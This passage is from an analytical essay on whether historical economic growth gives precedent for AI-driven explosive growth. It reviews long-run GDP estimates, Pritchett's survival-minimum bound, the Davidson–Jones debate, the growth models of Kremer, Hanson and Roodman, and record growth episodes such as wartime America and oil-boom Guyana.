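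Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that the world's average output per person rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, to 13.7 times its starting level. That is growth of about 1.3 percent a year. Most of the gain came late in this period. DeLong, in *The Reality of Economic Growth*, puts world growth per person at roughly 1 percent a year in the nineteenth century and about 2 percent in the twentieth.

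### The Industrial Revolution and before

During the Industrial Revolution, to which people often compare AI, output per person in Britain, where it began, grew more slowly than it does in an ordinary year now. Pritchett cites estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison that British output per person rose from $992 in 1700 to $2,740 in 1870, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. That 2.8-fold rise over 170 years works out to 0.6 percent a year. At the modern American growth rate, output per person would have risen 29-fold.

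British output per person grew by well under 1 percent a year in the decades around 1800, according to estimates by the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley. Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors later rebuilt the British accounts and also found slow growth. Older estimates were much higher and showed growth taking off in the late eighteenth century. They gave too much weight to industries such as cotton and iron, which grew very fast but were a small part of an economy where most people worked in farming, services and traditional trades. An industry that makes up 5 percent of output and grows by 10 percent a year adds only half a percentage point to total growth.

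The Industrial Revolution was exceptional because growth continued. According to Jones's figures, which are based on Maddison's work, output per person in Western Europe and the United States grew by 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24 percent from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. Some forecasters treat this acceleration as a precedent for AI.

Before 1820, incomes barely moved for centuries at a time. Jones puts income per person in the West at $590 in the year 1 and $1,240 in 1820, in 1990 dollars, so it took eighteen centuries to double. DeLong's world average rises by only about a third between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE. The Maddison Project's latest release adds estimates for 13 countries in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, these show pockets of growth before 1820, but the world economy began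 to accelerate only after that year.

| Period | Place | Real growth per person per year | Doubling time at that rate (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE–1500 | World | 0.005% | About 15,000 | DeLong |
| 1–1000 | The West | −0.03% | None | Jones |
| 1000–1500 | The West | 0.12% | 578 | Jones |
| 1500–1820 | The West | 0.15% | 462 | Jones |
| 1700–1870 | Britain | 0.6% | 116 | Pritchett |
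| 1820–1900 | The West | 1.24% | 56 | Jones |
| 1820–2020 | World | 1.3% | 53 | Groningen Growth and Development Centre |
| 1870–1960 | 17 countries that are now rich | 1.54% | 45 | Pritchett |
| 1870–2007 | United States | 2.03% | 34 | Jones |
| 1870–1929 | United States | 1.76% | 40 | Jones |
| 1930s (worst decade) | United States | 0.2% | 347 | Crestmont Research |
| 1940s (best decade) | United States | 4.2% | 17 | Crestmont Research |
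| 1950–1973 | United States | 2.50% | 28 | Jones |
| 1973–1995 | United States | 1.82% | 38 | Jones |
| 1995–2001 | United States | 2.55% | 28 | Jones |
| 2000–2024 | United States | 1.4% | 50 | Crestmont Research |
| 1950–2024 | World | 2.07% | 34 | O'Neill and colleagues |

Total output grew faster than output per person. Between the year 1 and 1820, the West's population rose from 19 million to 125 million and income per person roughly doubled, so total output became about 14 times as large. Technological progress mostly increased the population rather than income per person, which economists usually explain with an idea from Thomas Malthus. Better farming allowed more people to survive, but they had to share the same land, so each additional worker produced less and income per person fell back.

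### How historians estimate old incomes

No government measured GDP before the twentieth century. Even for the United States, official estimates begin only in 1929, as Rhode and Sutch's *Estimates of National Product Before 1929* explains. Researchers have reconstructed earlier years from surviving records, so the first six decades of the 2 percent growth trend rest on reconstructions, though good ones by historical standards.

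For earlier centuries, historians often start with wages and grain prices. Suppose a building labourer's daily wage bought eight kilograms of wheat in one century and ten in the next. The real daily wage rose by 25 percent. To turn this into annual income, a historian has to estimate how many days people worked. If they worked 250 days a year in the earlier century and 200 in the later one, annual income did not rise at all. Wages also exclude the income of landowners and families who farmed for themselves.

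Town sizes help historians estimate output in the rest of the economy. Most people in the countryside farmed, while craftsmen, merchants and officials tended to live in towns, so a growing urban share of the population suggests that farmers were producing a larger surplus and that other kinds of output were rising. Where even this evidence is missing, historians start from subsistence, the income a person needs to stay alive, and judge how far above it a society could have been. Usable records are so rare that *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* found regional estimates for 1750 only for Spain and Sweden. It tries to fill some of the gaps using biographies of hundreds of thousands of historical figures.

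Historians then have to express the results in modern dollars. Maddison compared countries' incomes at 1990 prices, then worked backwards using estimates of each country's past growth. Errors in those estimates accumulate over time. If a country's income is $20,000 today, an estimated growth rate of 2 percent a year over the past 120 years implies a starting income of about $1,860. If the true rate was 1.7 percent, the starting income was about $2,650, or 42 percent higher.

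*Rebasing 'Maddison'* (Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues, 2018) reports that new estimates of relative incomes often differ markedly from those projected back from one modern benchmark. One alternative is to compare countries directly at the prices of the time. The economic historian Peter Lindert, whose estimates are described in a VoxEU column, calculated how many bare-bones baskets of necessities each country's income could buy. By this measure, the poor countries of the Eastern Hemisphere were even poorer relative to Britain than Maddison had thought.

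The Maddison Project has changed its method more than once. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) keeps the 1990 comparison as the main anchor but adds a 2011 comparison for recent decades and one between the United States and Britain in 1909. An earlier review, *The Maddison Project* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2014), led to a reassessment of Western European incomes before 1820 but confirmed Maddison's estimates for Asia.

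Estimates of past output per person are uncertain even for well-studied countries such as the United States and Britain. In Maddison's original figures, the United States overtook Britain early in the twentieth century. According to Our World in Data's summary of the later dispute, two researchers argued in 2003 that the United States already led in the 1870s, Broadberry disagreed, and newer evidence suggests that American settlers were probably richer than the British in the eighteenth century. In the figures Pritchett used, Britain was a third richer than the United States in 1870.

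Errors of this size have little effect on estimates of growth over very long periods. If income in the West in the year 1 was half of Jones's $590, growth up to 1820 was 0.08 percent a year instead of 0.04 percent. Both are close to zero compared with 2 percent. The errors matter much more over shorter periods. If income in 1500 was 50 percent higher than Jones's figure, growth from then until 1820 falls from 0.15 percent a year to 0.02 percent. If it was a third lower, growth rises to 0.27 percent. The old figures are good enough to show that pre-industrial growth was very slow, but they are much weaker evidence that it was faster in one early period than in another.

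### Why growth must have been near zero

Pritchett reaches the same conclusion with almost no historical data. People can't live for long below some minimum income, so if we know a country's income at a later date, we can put an upper limit on how fast its income could have grown before then.

Pritchett sets the minimum at $250 per person a year, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, for three reasons. First, no country has consistently had a lower income. The lowest five-year average in the data was $275, in Ethiopia in the early 1960s, although Uganda briefly fell to $220 during its civil war. Second, $250 corresponds to only about 1,600 calories a day, while people need 2,000 to 2,400 to work productively, and nearly all recorded national averages below 1,600 come from famines or other disasters. Third, Pritchett's estimates imply that at $250 about 765 of every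 1,000 children would die before the age of five, and a population cannot sustain itself if more than about 600 do.

American income in 1870 was $2,063 in the same dollars. Let S be the survival minimum, Y the later income and g the growth rate. Going backwards from Y, income reaches S after

t = ln(Y / S) / ln(1 + g)

years. With growth of 2 percent, this is ln 8.25 / ln 1.02, or 107 years. If American income had always grown at its modern rate, it would have been at the survival minimum in 1763, and everyone would have been starving before that. At 1 percent, income reaches the minimum in 1658. At 0.1 percent, it takes about 2,100 years and reaches it in the third century BCE.

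The exact minimum has little effect on the date. Halving it to $125 adds one doubling time of 35 years, which moves the date from 1763 back to 1728. The argument also applies to Britain, which was richer than the United States in 1870 by these estimates. Even if the British had been at the $250 minimum in the year 1, reaching $2,740 by 1870 would have required average growth of only 0.13 percent a year. If they had been at that minimum ten thousand years before 1870, they would have needed 0.024 percent a year.

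Pritchett devised the calculation for a different purpose, to show that the gap between rich and poor countries has widened enormously. Chad's income in 1990 was $399. If it had grown as fast as American income since 1870, it would have been about $46 in 1870, far too little to live on. So we can infer that Chad grew more slowly, even though nobody recorded its income in 1870.

The limit applies only to average growth over a long period. A society could become much richer for a century and then lose those gains to war, disease or a growing population, which would fit the pockets of early growth in the Maddison data. Pritchett also suspects that many estimates of very old incomes depend on the same reasoning, because historians would have rejected any figure too low for people to survive. Where that is true, the estimates and the argument do not independently confirm each other.

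DeLong's world average is well below Pritchett's minimum in the year 1 ($135) and in 1500 ($175), and reaches $250 only in 1800. Maddison's estimates for India, China and Indonesia in 1820 are all above $500. Different treatment of new goods may explain part of the gap. In a post on Equitable Growth, DeLong objects to valuing past output at recent prices without allowing for how little choice people had. Someone in 1500 could not buy antibiotics or a train ticket at any price. Counting that as poverty lowers estimates of past income, even for people who had enough to eat, and raises estimates of growth since then above conventional figures.

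## Does past acceleration make another tenfold rise plausible?

Gross world product has never grown by anything close to 30 percent a year, but Davidson says that 3 percent growth was once unprecedented too. By his figures, world output had never grown faster than 0.03 percent a year by 5000 BCE. The rate was about 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent in 1900. Someone in 1750 who ruled out growth far above the highest rate on record would have been wrong. Growth of 30 percent would be another tenfold rise, and Davidson argues that nobody should dismiss it merely because it is far above any past rate.

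| Rise in world growth | Ratio | Difference | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% to 0.3% | 10 | 0.27 points | About 6,000 years |
| 0.3% to 3% | 10 | 2.7 points | More than 150 years |
| 3% to 30% by 2100 | 10 | 27 points | 74 years from 2026 |

Davidson accepts that reaching 30 percent growth by 2100 would be the fastest tenfold rise yet, but adds that the rises have been getting quicker. In 1700, it would have been a mistake to expect the next rise to take thousands of years just because the last one had.

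Davidson's report puts the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10 percent. He doesn't claim that history makes 30 percent growth likely, and history contributes little to his estimate directly. He multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth follows. Elsewhere in the report, he puts the overall chance of explosive growth at about 30 percent.

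### Ratio or difference?

The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who wrote *The Facts of Economic Growth*) reviewed Davidson's report. He agrees that growth accelerated enormously in the nineteenth century and considers Pritchett's survival argument close to definitive, but he objects to describing the acceleration as a ratio.

The ratio depends on a starting rate that nobody knows. If growth was once 0.3 percent a year, the rise to 3 percent was tenfold. If it was 0.1 percent, the rise was thirtyfold, and repeating it would bring growth of 90 percent. If it was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and repeating it would bring growth of 300 percent. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. But the increase is between 2.7 and 3 percentage points in every case. Jones concludes that growth has risen by about 3 points in the past, which would now take it to 6 percent, and has never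 risen by anything like 30 points.

Davidson replied with an imaginary conversation between two economists in 1600. The first says that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, so it could rise to 3 percent. The second objects that the ratio is unreliable, that growth has only been shown to rise by about 0.3 percentage points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years would be absurd. The first economist turned out to be right. To stop the ratio from growing without limit, Davidson also proposed counting a starting rate only if human societies sustained it for several consecutive doublings of world output.

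The conversation undermines Jones's use of the difference. On Davidson's figures, the largest rise anyone could have known about in 1600 was 0.27 percentage points. Repeating it would have taken growth to 0.57 percent, but growth eventually reached 3 percent. Jones is right that historians can measure the difference more reliably than the ratio, but that doesn't mean the next rise can't be larger than the last.

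Davidson's rule excludes a starting growth rate of zero, because an economy that doesn't grow never doubles, but it may not keep the ratio near ten as he intends. His own starting rate of 0.03 percent could still qualify, since output takes about 2,300 years to double at that rate and three doublings would fit into 7,000 years. Going from 0.03 to 3 percent is a hundredfold rise, and another rise of that size would bring growth to Jones's 300 percent. Davidson could answer that the first hundredfold rise took two stages and thousands of years, but then the argument would depend on how quickly growth can change, which the ratio alone doesn't measure.

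The rule also works only for total output. Income per person in the West only doubled over the eighteen centuries before 1820, so no pre-industrial growth rate of income per person comes close to satisfying it. Growth per person has risen once, from almost nothing to about 2 percent a year, and the starting rate is too close to zero for the ratio to be meaningful. Most of the early growth in Davidson's series came from population growth. This makes the precedent less direct than "growth has risen tenfold before" suggests, though the series could still be the right one if AI systems become the new workers.

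The argument is also weak on timing. The optimist of 1600 had to wait until about 1900 to be proved right. Anyone who predicted, in any century since 5000 BCE, that growth would rise tenfold within a hundred years would have been wrong, because even the faster of the two rises took more than 150 years. Past acceleration is a good answer to someone who calls 30 percent growth impossible, but it is poor evidence that such growth will arrive this century. Davidson told Jones that the sensitivity of the ratio made him less inclined to rely on it.

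### An industrial revolution's worth of growth

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) used the same kind of ratio in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* and got a far smaller number. They added AI to DICE, a standard model of how the world economy and the climate affect each other. They found little direct evidence on which to base a high-growth scenario, so they measured how much each earlier industrial revolution had multiplied growth.

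| Revolution | Growth before | Growth after | Multiple | Difference per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (about 1760–1840), productivity in England | 2% a decade | 5% a decade | 2.5 | About 0.3 points |
| Second (about 1870–1914), world output per person | 0.54% a year | 1.20% a year | 2.24 | 0.66 points |
| Third (after 1970), world output per person | 1.20% a year | 2.50% a year | 2.08 | 1.30 points |

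Without AI, output per person in their model grows by 1.8 percent a year in 2100. AI as important as an industrial revolution raises that to 4.1 percent, about 2.3 times as much. If AI matters only as much as earlier information technology did, growth is 2.1 percent. These rates exclude economic damage from climate warming.

Ye and colleagues call the 4.1 percent annual growth in the industrial-revolution scenario "explosive". That rate would make income per person 2.7 times as high after 25 years, but it is about a seventh of Davidson's threshold and within the range that Moll and Imas treat as a reasonable baseline for rich countries. So a forecaster who says AI will be "a new industrial revolution" may mean growth of 4 percent or 30 percent a year.

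The product of the three multiples is 11.6, so Davidson's tenfold rise roughly corresponds to all three revolutions in succession, which explains much of the gap. Jones's objection applies here too. If AI added as many percentage points as any one of the revolutions did, instead of multiplying growth by the same factor, growth in 2100 would be between 2.1 and 3.1 percent.

The multiple for the digital revolution is the least convincing. Growth in the United States and other rich countries slowed in the revolution's early decades. Much of the world's growth per person since 1970 came from poorer countries catching up, which depended more on factories and trade than on computers. Leaving out the digital revolution would change the scenario little, though, because the other two multiples are slightly higher.

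### Models that extend the acceleration

The strongest historical case for explosive growth comes from models that give a reason for the acceleration. Michael Kremer's model of 1993, one of several that Davidson discusses, starts from the idea that more people have more ideas. Let P be the world's population. If everyone is equally likely to invent something useful, technology improves at a rate proportional to P. In a Malthusian economy, population grows in step with technology. Putting the two together gives

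growth rate of P = c × P

where c is a constant. Twice as many people means growth that is twice as fast. The solution is a hyperbola,

P = 1 / (c × (t* − t))

in which t is the date and t* is the date when population becomes infinite.

Kremer tested the idea on five regions that were isolated from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, off the Tasmanian coast. According to Davidson, by 1500 the regions ranked in exactly the same order by level of technology as by original population. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not have been the cause.

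In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, an October 2026 paper on the timing of a possible AI takeoff, notes that the date is a month away and the world's population is still finite. On a hyperbola like theirs, the growth rate at any moment is one divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity. Theirs implied growth of 1.5 percent a year in 1960, which was plausible, and 10 percent by November 2016. Actual growth has averaged a little over 1 percent a year since 2000.

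Hanson (2000) describes history as a series of separate growth modes instead of a smooth acceleration. In its simplest form, world output is a sum of exponentials:

Y = c₁e^(g₁t) + c₂e^(g₂t) + c₃e^(g₃t)

The terms stand for hunting, farming and industry, and each g is a growth rate. A new mode starts tiny but grows much faster than the one before it, so it eventually makes up nearly all output. Robin Hanson's preferred version also lets neighbouring modes replace or support each other, which makes the change to farming sharp and the change to industry gradual. In his fit, farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the mode before.

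In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) put the doubling time of the industrial economy at 15 years. If the pattern repeated with a growth mode a hundred times faster, output would double about every eight weeks. In 1998 he thought the next mode might begin within about 50 years, with output doubling every one month to four years. Even the slow end means growth of 19 percent a year. The forecast uses the size of only two past transitions, one of them in prehistory, as a guide to the size of the next. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls Hanson's paper the main attempt to work out whether a still faster mode could follow.

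David Roodman, an adviser at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BCE. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, found that, given the size of the world economy in 2019, an explosion was essentially inevitable, with 2047 as the median date for infinite output. Without the shocks, and slightly simplified, growth in the model follows

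growth rate of Y = a × Y^B = 1 / (B × (t* − t))

where Y is world output and a and B are constants. If B were zero, growth would be constant. If it were one, the curve would be Kremer's hyperbola.

Davidson reports that the model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7 percent. Together with the 2047 date, that implies a B of about 0.53, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 45 percent, and each doubling takes about 69 percent as long as the one before. Starting in 2020, the first doubling would take 8.3 years, the second 5.7 and the third 4.0. Infinitely many doublings, shortening at that rate, would take 27 years in total, which is how output can become infinite on a particular date.

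Growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a quantity A whose growth rate equals the logarithm of A. Successive doublings then take times proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these times is infinite, so A never becomes infinite. If the growth rate instead equals the square of the logarithm, the times shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their sum is finite, so A does reach infinity in a finite time. Estimates of ancient output are too rough to show which kind of curve growth has followed, so Roodman's date of 2047 depends heavily on the equation he chose.

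| Model | What sets the growth rate | Result if extended | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer (1993) | Number of people | Infinite population on a fixed date | Population growth has slowed |
| Hanson | Which mode is dominant | Output doubles in weeks | Only two earlier transitions |
| Roodman | Size of the world economy | Infinite output, median date 2047 | Predicted 7% growth for 2020, when about 3% was normal |

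Nobody expects output to become infinite, as Roodman's model projects. Roodman notes that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources, which an exploding economy can use up, and that the explosion may then end in collapse. He takes the fit as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods. Davidson argues that a model can be useful within limits and fail beyond them, as many scientific theories do. That is a fair defence of using a model to project growth up to 30 percent, but it doesn't address errors the model already makes. In Roodman's model, the median date for reaching 30 percent growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065.

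### One step or many?

Those errors are large. The simplified formula implies world growth of about 9 percent by 2026, but actual growth is less than half that. Davidson reports that output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of Roodman's predictions, which is lower than expected but not wildly so. When Roodman fitted the model to French output per person, every observation after 1870 was below the median prediction.

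The May 2026 version of Roodman's paper reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. In a well-calibrated model, only about a fifth would. The excess suggests that the model allows for more randomness than the data contain. The ancient data may be too smooth, since historians often filled the gaps between a few rough estimates.

World growth has not accelerated since about 1960. Acceleration had paused before and then resumed. Output grew only 1.7-fold between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, and not at all from 1200 to 1400. The current pause is shorter, but output has grown far more during it, rising 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020. In the richest countries, Davidson finds little sign of acceleration since about 1900, although their output has grown ten- to fifteenfold and they have devoted more and more of their resources to research.

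A simpler reading is that the growth rate rose only once. It was close to zero for thousands of years, rose between roughly 1500 and 1900, and has been fairly steady since. Ben Garfinkel proposed a gradual, one-time rise like this when discussing his post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Davidson says that most papers on very long-run growth also emphasise a structural change around the Industrial Revolution.

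The data can't settle the question. Davidson thinks true growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, in which case it rose in a single step rather than accelerating smoothly. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman called the data so bad that sophisticated mathematics may give no more insight than verbal argument. He also warned that almost anything, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits the data if the modeller isn't precise about the errors.

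Davidson points out that changing the old data hardly changes the forecasts. When Roodman pushed every data point to the edge of its uncertainty range, the median date for explosive growth moved by less than five years. But this shows only that the equation gives stable answers. As Davidson acknowledges, such models will eventually predict an explosion from any series in which growth rises on average. That includes a series in which growth rose only once, in a single step. Starting the data later also delays the predicted explosion. The model puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 50% only if the data begin in 1300 or earlier.

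Davidson built a version of the forecast that starts from today's growth of about 3 percent. Its median date for explosive growth is 2082, about 40 years after Roodman's, and its 80 percent range runs from 2035 to 2870. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but it probably reflects what we can infer from the growth record alone. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly finds it unclear whether forecasters should extrapolate from the long acceleration or the recent slowdown.

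Davidson's better argument explains why the acceleration stopped. Before about 1880, more output led to a larger population, which produced more ideas and still more output. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output made people richer and better educated, but it no longer increased the population, so this feedback ended. Unlike the fitted curves, this explanation fits the steady growth since then.

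It also suggests how AI could speed up growth. If machines could do everything workers do, the economy could once again turn output into workers, by building them. Doubling the workers and capital would double output even with the same technology, because existing ideas could be used in twice as many factories. With better technology as well, output would more than double, and growth would accelerate as it did before 1880.

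If AI replaces human labour, then, the historical record offers a precedent for accelerating growth. Someone who thinks growth rose in a single step can reject that precedent, but Davidson points out that they would still have to explain why a second step is impossible. On either view, the record doesn't show whether AI will be able to replace workers, or how soon.

### How rich would 30 percent growth make people?

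Jones also writes that at 30 percent growth, incomes would double about every 2.5 years, making people 1,000 times richer after 25 years. The exact figure is 706 times, because doubling takes slightly longer than 2.5 years. A thousandfold increase would take just over 26 years. American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so Jones says those 25 years would have to contain all the productivity gains in human history ten times over.

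Jones's figure of 100 is about right. Americans in 1870 had eight times Pritchett's survival minimum and have become roughly 20 times richer since, for a total rise of about 160 times. The "ten times over" is harder to defend. Jones gets it by dividing 1,000 by 100, but repeated rises multiply, so a hundredfold rise that happens twice makes people 10,000 times richer. A 706-fold rise is therefore about 1.4 repetitions of the hundredfold rise. In dollars, however, the gain would be about 700 times everything gained so far. The proportional count is the natural one for growth rates, and even by that count the projection is extreme, because it fits more than the whole rise from bare survival to present-day American income into 25 years.

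Davidson made a different objection, that much of humanity's early progress went into supporting more people instead of making them richer. Jones conceded that he may have overstated the comparison. Davidson prefers to say that ten years of 30 percent growth would bring as much progress as a century of 3 percent growth. More exactly, it would match 89 years of growth at 3 percent, or 132 years at 2 percent, the rate at which output per person has grown in the richest countries.

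He also suggested an easier way to picture a hundredfold rise. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world output per person was about $10,000. Raising everyone to $1 million a year would multiply output by 100, which would take 18 years at 30 percent growth. If some people consume $10 million a year, matching them would take a thousandfold rise. The World Bank's current average is about $22,000, adjusted for price differences between countries, so reaching $1 million from there would take only a 45-fold rise.

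The example shows that people still want more at ten times today's average income. It is less convincing on Davidson's other point, that such a rise wouldn't need much new infrastructure. Eight billion people living like millionaires would need many more houses, aircraft and power stations. Some things the rich buy, such as a house on a particular bay or other people's full-time attention, also can't be provided to everyone.

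Jones replied that Davidson had changed the subject, because models of AI and growth usually concern the most advanced economies, and raising everyone else to an existing standard is catch-up growth. Average income in the United States is about 100 times that in the poorest countries, and most of the world's people live in countries that consume a fifth to a twentieth as much as the most advanced ones, or even less. The technology to close these gaps has existed for decades, but corruption, conflict and weak property rights have kept many countries from using it, and Jones sees no argument for how AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that a shortage of skills also keeps countries poor, and that AI could supply skilled work directly. He notes that highly skilled people who move to poor countries usually still earn high salaries there.

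Whichever view is right, existing income gaps are a useful scale because people can visit places where incomes differ by these multiples. The table shows how many years of steady growth each multiple requires, assuming American output per person is about $90,000.

| Rise in income | Multiple | At 2% | At 10% | At 15% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average to American average | 4 | 70 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years |
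| Far end of the usual gap between poor and rich countries | 20 | 151 years | 31 years | 21 years | 11 years |
| World average to $1 million | 45 | 192 years | 40 years | 27 years | 15 years |
| Poorest countries to the United States | 100 | 233 years | 48 years | 33 years | 18 years |
| Jones's thousandfold rise | 1,000 | 349 years | 72 years | 49 years | 26 years |

After 25 years of growth at Amodei's 10 percent, Americans would be almost eleven times richer than they are now. That gap is about as wide as the one between Americans and people in many poorer countries today. After 25 years at Aschenbrenner's 30 percent, the gap between future and present Americans would be seven times wider than any between two countries now. The resulting incomes therefore differ much more than the growth rates do.

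Reaching such levels at the frontier would also mean replacing most existing infrastructure and skills. Jones points out that the move from horses to aircraft left the world with few stables, and with airports, supply chains and trained pilots in their place. Something hundreds of times more productive than an aircraft would make all of that obsolete within a couple of decades, and the owners and workers who stood to lose would try to stop it. Davidson thinks this resistance could delay growth significantly but not prevent it for good, because a single region that allowed full automation would outgrow the others until they allowed it too.

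The two also disagreed about how tightly the weak links, the tasks AI can't do, would limit output. Jones said that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson got a fourfold rise from the standard formula

gain in output = (1 − s)^(1/ρ)

where s is the share of tasks that AI does and ρ depends on the elasticity of substitution. He used a ρ of −0.5, for an elasticity of two-thirds, so the gain is 0.5^(−2), or 4. Jones's figure requires an elasticity of about 0.37. Davidson's calculation also leaves everyone in their old jobs. If the workers whom AI replaced moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise eightfold, which is enough for about eight years of growth at 30 percent.

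By the end of the exchange, Jones and Davidson were closer on how long such growth might last. Growth of 30 percent a year for a century would make people about 250 billion times richer, which Jones considers practically the same as infinity. He found a limited period, "like a decade", more plausible. Davidson agreed that 30 percent growth in what people consume becomes less plausible the longer it lasts, but he thinks total output could keep growing at that rate for longer if it includes what AI systems and robots use. A decade at 30 percent would make people about 14 times richer, a gain no country at the frontier has made in less than a century.

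## What are the fastest growth rates on record, and are they fair comparisons?

Several economies have grown by more than 15 percent in a year, and a few by far more than 30 percent. In the World Bank's data, Equatorial Guinea's output rose by about 150 percent in 1997, when the country had well under a million people and was bringing offshore oil fields into production. Whether a record like this is a fair comparison for AI-driven growth depends on what caused it.

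Werker (2012), in *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, found 33 countries whose real GDP grew by an average of at least 10 percent a year for eight years or more between 1960 and 2010. None did it twice. Many of these booms had more than one cause. Exports of oil, diamonds and other natural resources helped drive 17 of them, and market reforms helped drive 13. Foreign aid or money from relatives abroad contributed to nine, recovery from war to nine, and public spending on infrastructure or education to five. Technology appears in Werker's summary of the causes only for Japan, which was adopting it.

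These are rates for total output. Population in the 33 countries grew by about 2.8 percent a year, so growth of 10 percent meant only about 7 percent per person. South Korea, one of the great successes of the period, is not on the list.

### Catching up

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China sustained fast growth for longer than any other sizeable economies. Japan's output per person grew by 9.0 percent a year from 1960 to 1970, according to FRED's *Real GDP per Capita in Japan (DISCONTINUED)*. Its fastest year of the 1960s was 1968, when output per person grew by 11.6 percent, according to World Bank figures reproduced in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Japan*. South Korea's total output grew by nearly 15 percent in 1973, and China's output per person grew by a little under 14 percent in 2007.

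For longer periods, Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, report that output per person grew 6.8 percent a year in Taiwan from 1962 to 1994. Their figures imply growth of 6.9 percent a year in South Korea from 1962 to 1991 and 8.2 percent in China from 1977 to 2010. At these rates, output per person grew sevenfold in South Korea, eightfold in Taiwan and 13-fold in China. At 2 percent a year, it would not quite have doubled in any of them.

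Japan's record shows why a frontier economy can't grow this way. By Maddison's estimates, Japanese output per person was 20 percent of the American level in 1950 and 69 percent in 1973. Japan's growth over those years has two parts:

1 + Japanese growth = (1 + American growth) × (1 + growth of Japanese income relative to American income)

About 2.5 percentage points of Japan's 8.1 percent growth matched growth in the United States, and the rest came from closing the gap between the two economies (1.081 = 1.025 × 1.055). A frontier economy has no gap to close, so only the first part applies to it.

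Copying is faster than inventing because someone else has already done the trial and error. In the 1950s Japanese steelmakers licensed a furnace design that Austrian engineers had proven. Poorer countries can also move people from farms into factories, where they produce much more, and investment brings higher returns where machines are scarce. All three sources of growth shrink as a country gets richer.

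### The United States at war

The fastest growth in the official American record, which starts in 1930, came during the Second World War. DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, which uses Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, shows real GDP growing by 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 in 1942 and 17.0 in 1943, a total of 64 percent over the three years. This is the most interesting case for AI because the United States was already a very large frontier economy.

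More than half of the increase came from putting more people to work. Civilian employment and the armed forces together grew 32 percent, from 48.1 million people in 1940 to 63.5 million in 1943, according to official estimates. Unemployment fell by 7 million, which accounts for almost half of the additional workers. Many of the others were women and young people who had not been looking for jobs. Output per worker also rose about 24 percent, as people worked longer hours and factories that had been partly idle since the Depression ran at full capacity.

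Nearly all of the additional output went to the war. Military spending rose from about 2 percent of GDP in 1940 to roughly 40 percent in 1943, and the growth in output over those years equals 39 percent of 1943 GDP. The rest of the economy therefore produced about as much as before. Investment unrelated to the war fell from $16.7 billion to $2.7 billion. Income per person after taxes and inflation rose by 33 percent, according to FRED's *Real Disposable Personal Income*, but households could not buy new cars and saved much of the money.

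Price controls make the real growth rates less reliable. Dividing growth in current dollars by real growth gives the price increase that statisticians recorded:

1 + price increase = (1 + growth in current dollars) / (1 + real growth)

The current-dollar growth rates in FRED's *Average of GDP and GDI, current dollars* imply that recorded prices rose by about 7 percent in 1941, 8 percent in 1942 and 5 percent in 1943, or 22 percent in all. The government capped many prices from 1942, so shortages, rationing and poorer quality replaced some price rises. If the true increase over the three years were 35 percent, real growth would have averaged about 14 percent a year instead of 18. When the controls ended after the war, recorded prices caught up, so the recorded 11.6 percent fall in real GDP in 1946 overstates the true fall. Even so, output did not pass its 1944 level until 1951.

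Comparisons with the war can also make a forecast sound more extreme than it is. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, wrote that under the fastest AI scenarios, American growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. The survey appears to be the one by Karger and colleagues, in which the economists' median forecast was 3.5 percent annual growth if AI progresses rapidly. American output grew faster than that from 1950 to 1973, at about 4 percent a year, and it grew by 6.2 percent in 2021.

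### Oil

Guyana has had the fastest growth per person in the world over the past decade, according to Our World in Data's *Guyana's oil-driven economy has seen the world's fastest growth in GDP*. Oil production there began in December 2019. Output per person grew by 43.5 percent in 2020, 18.9 percent in 2021, 62.1 percent in 2022, 33.0 percent in 2023, 43.0 percent in 2024 and an estimated 14.8 percent in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Guyana*.

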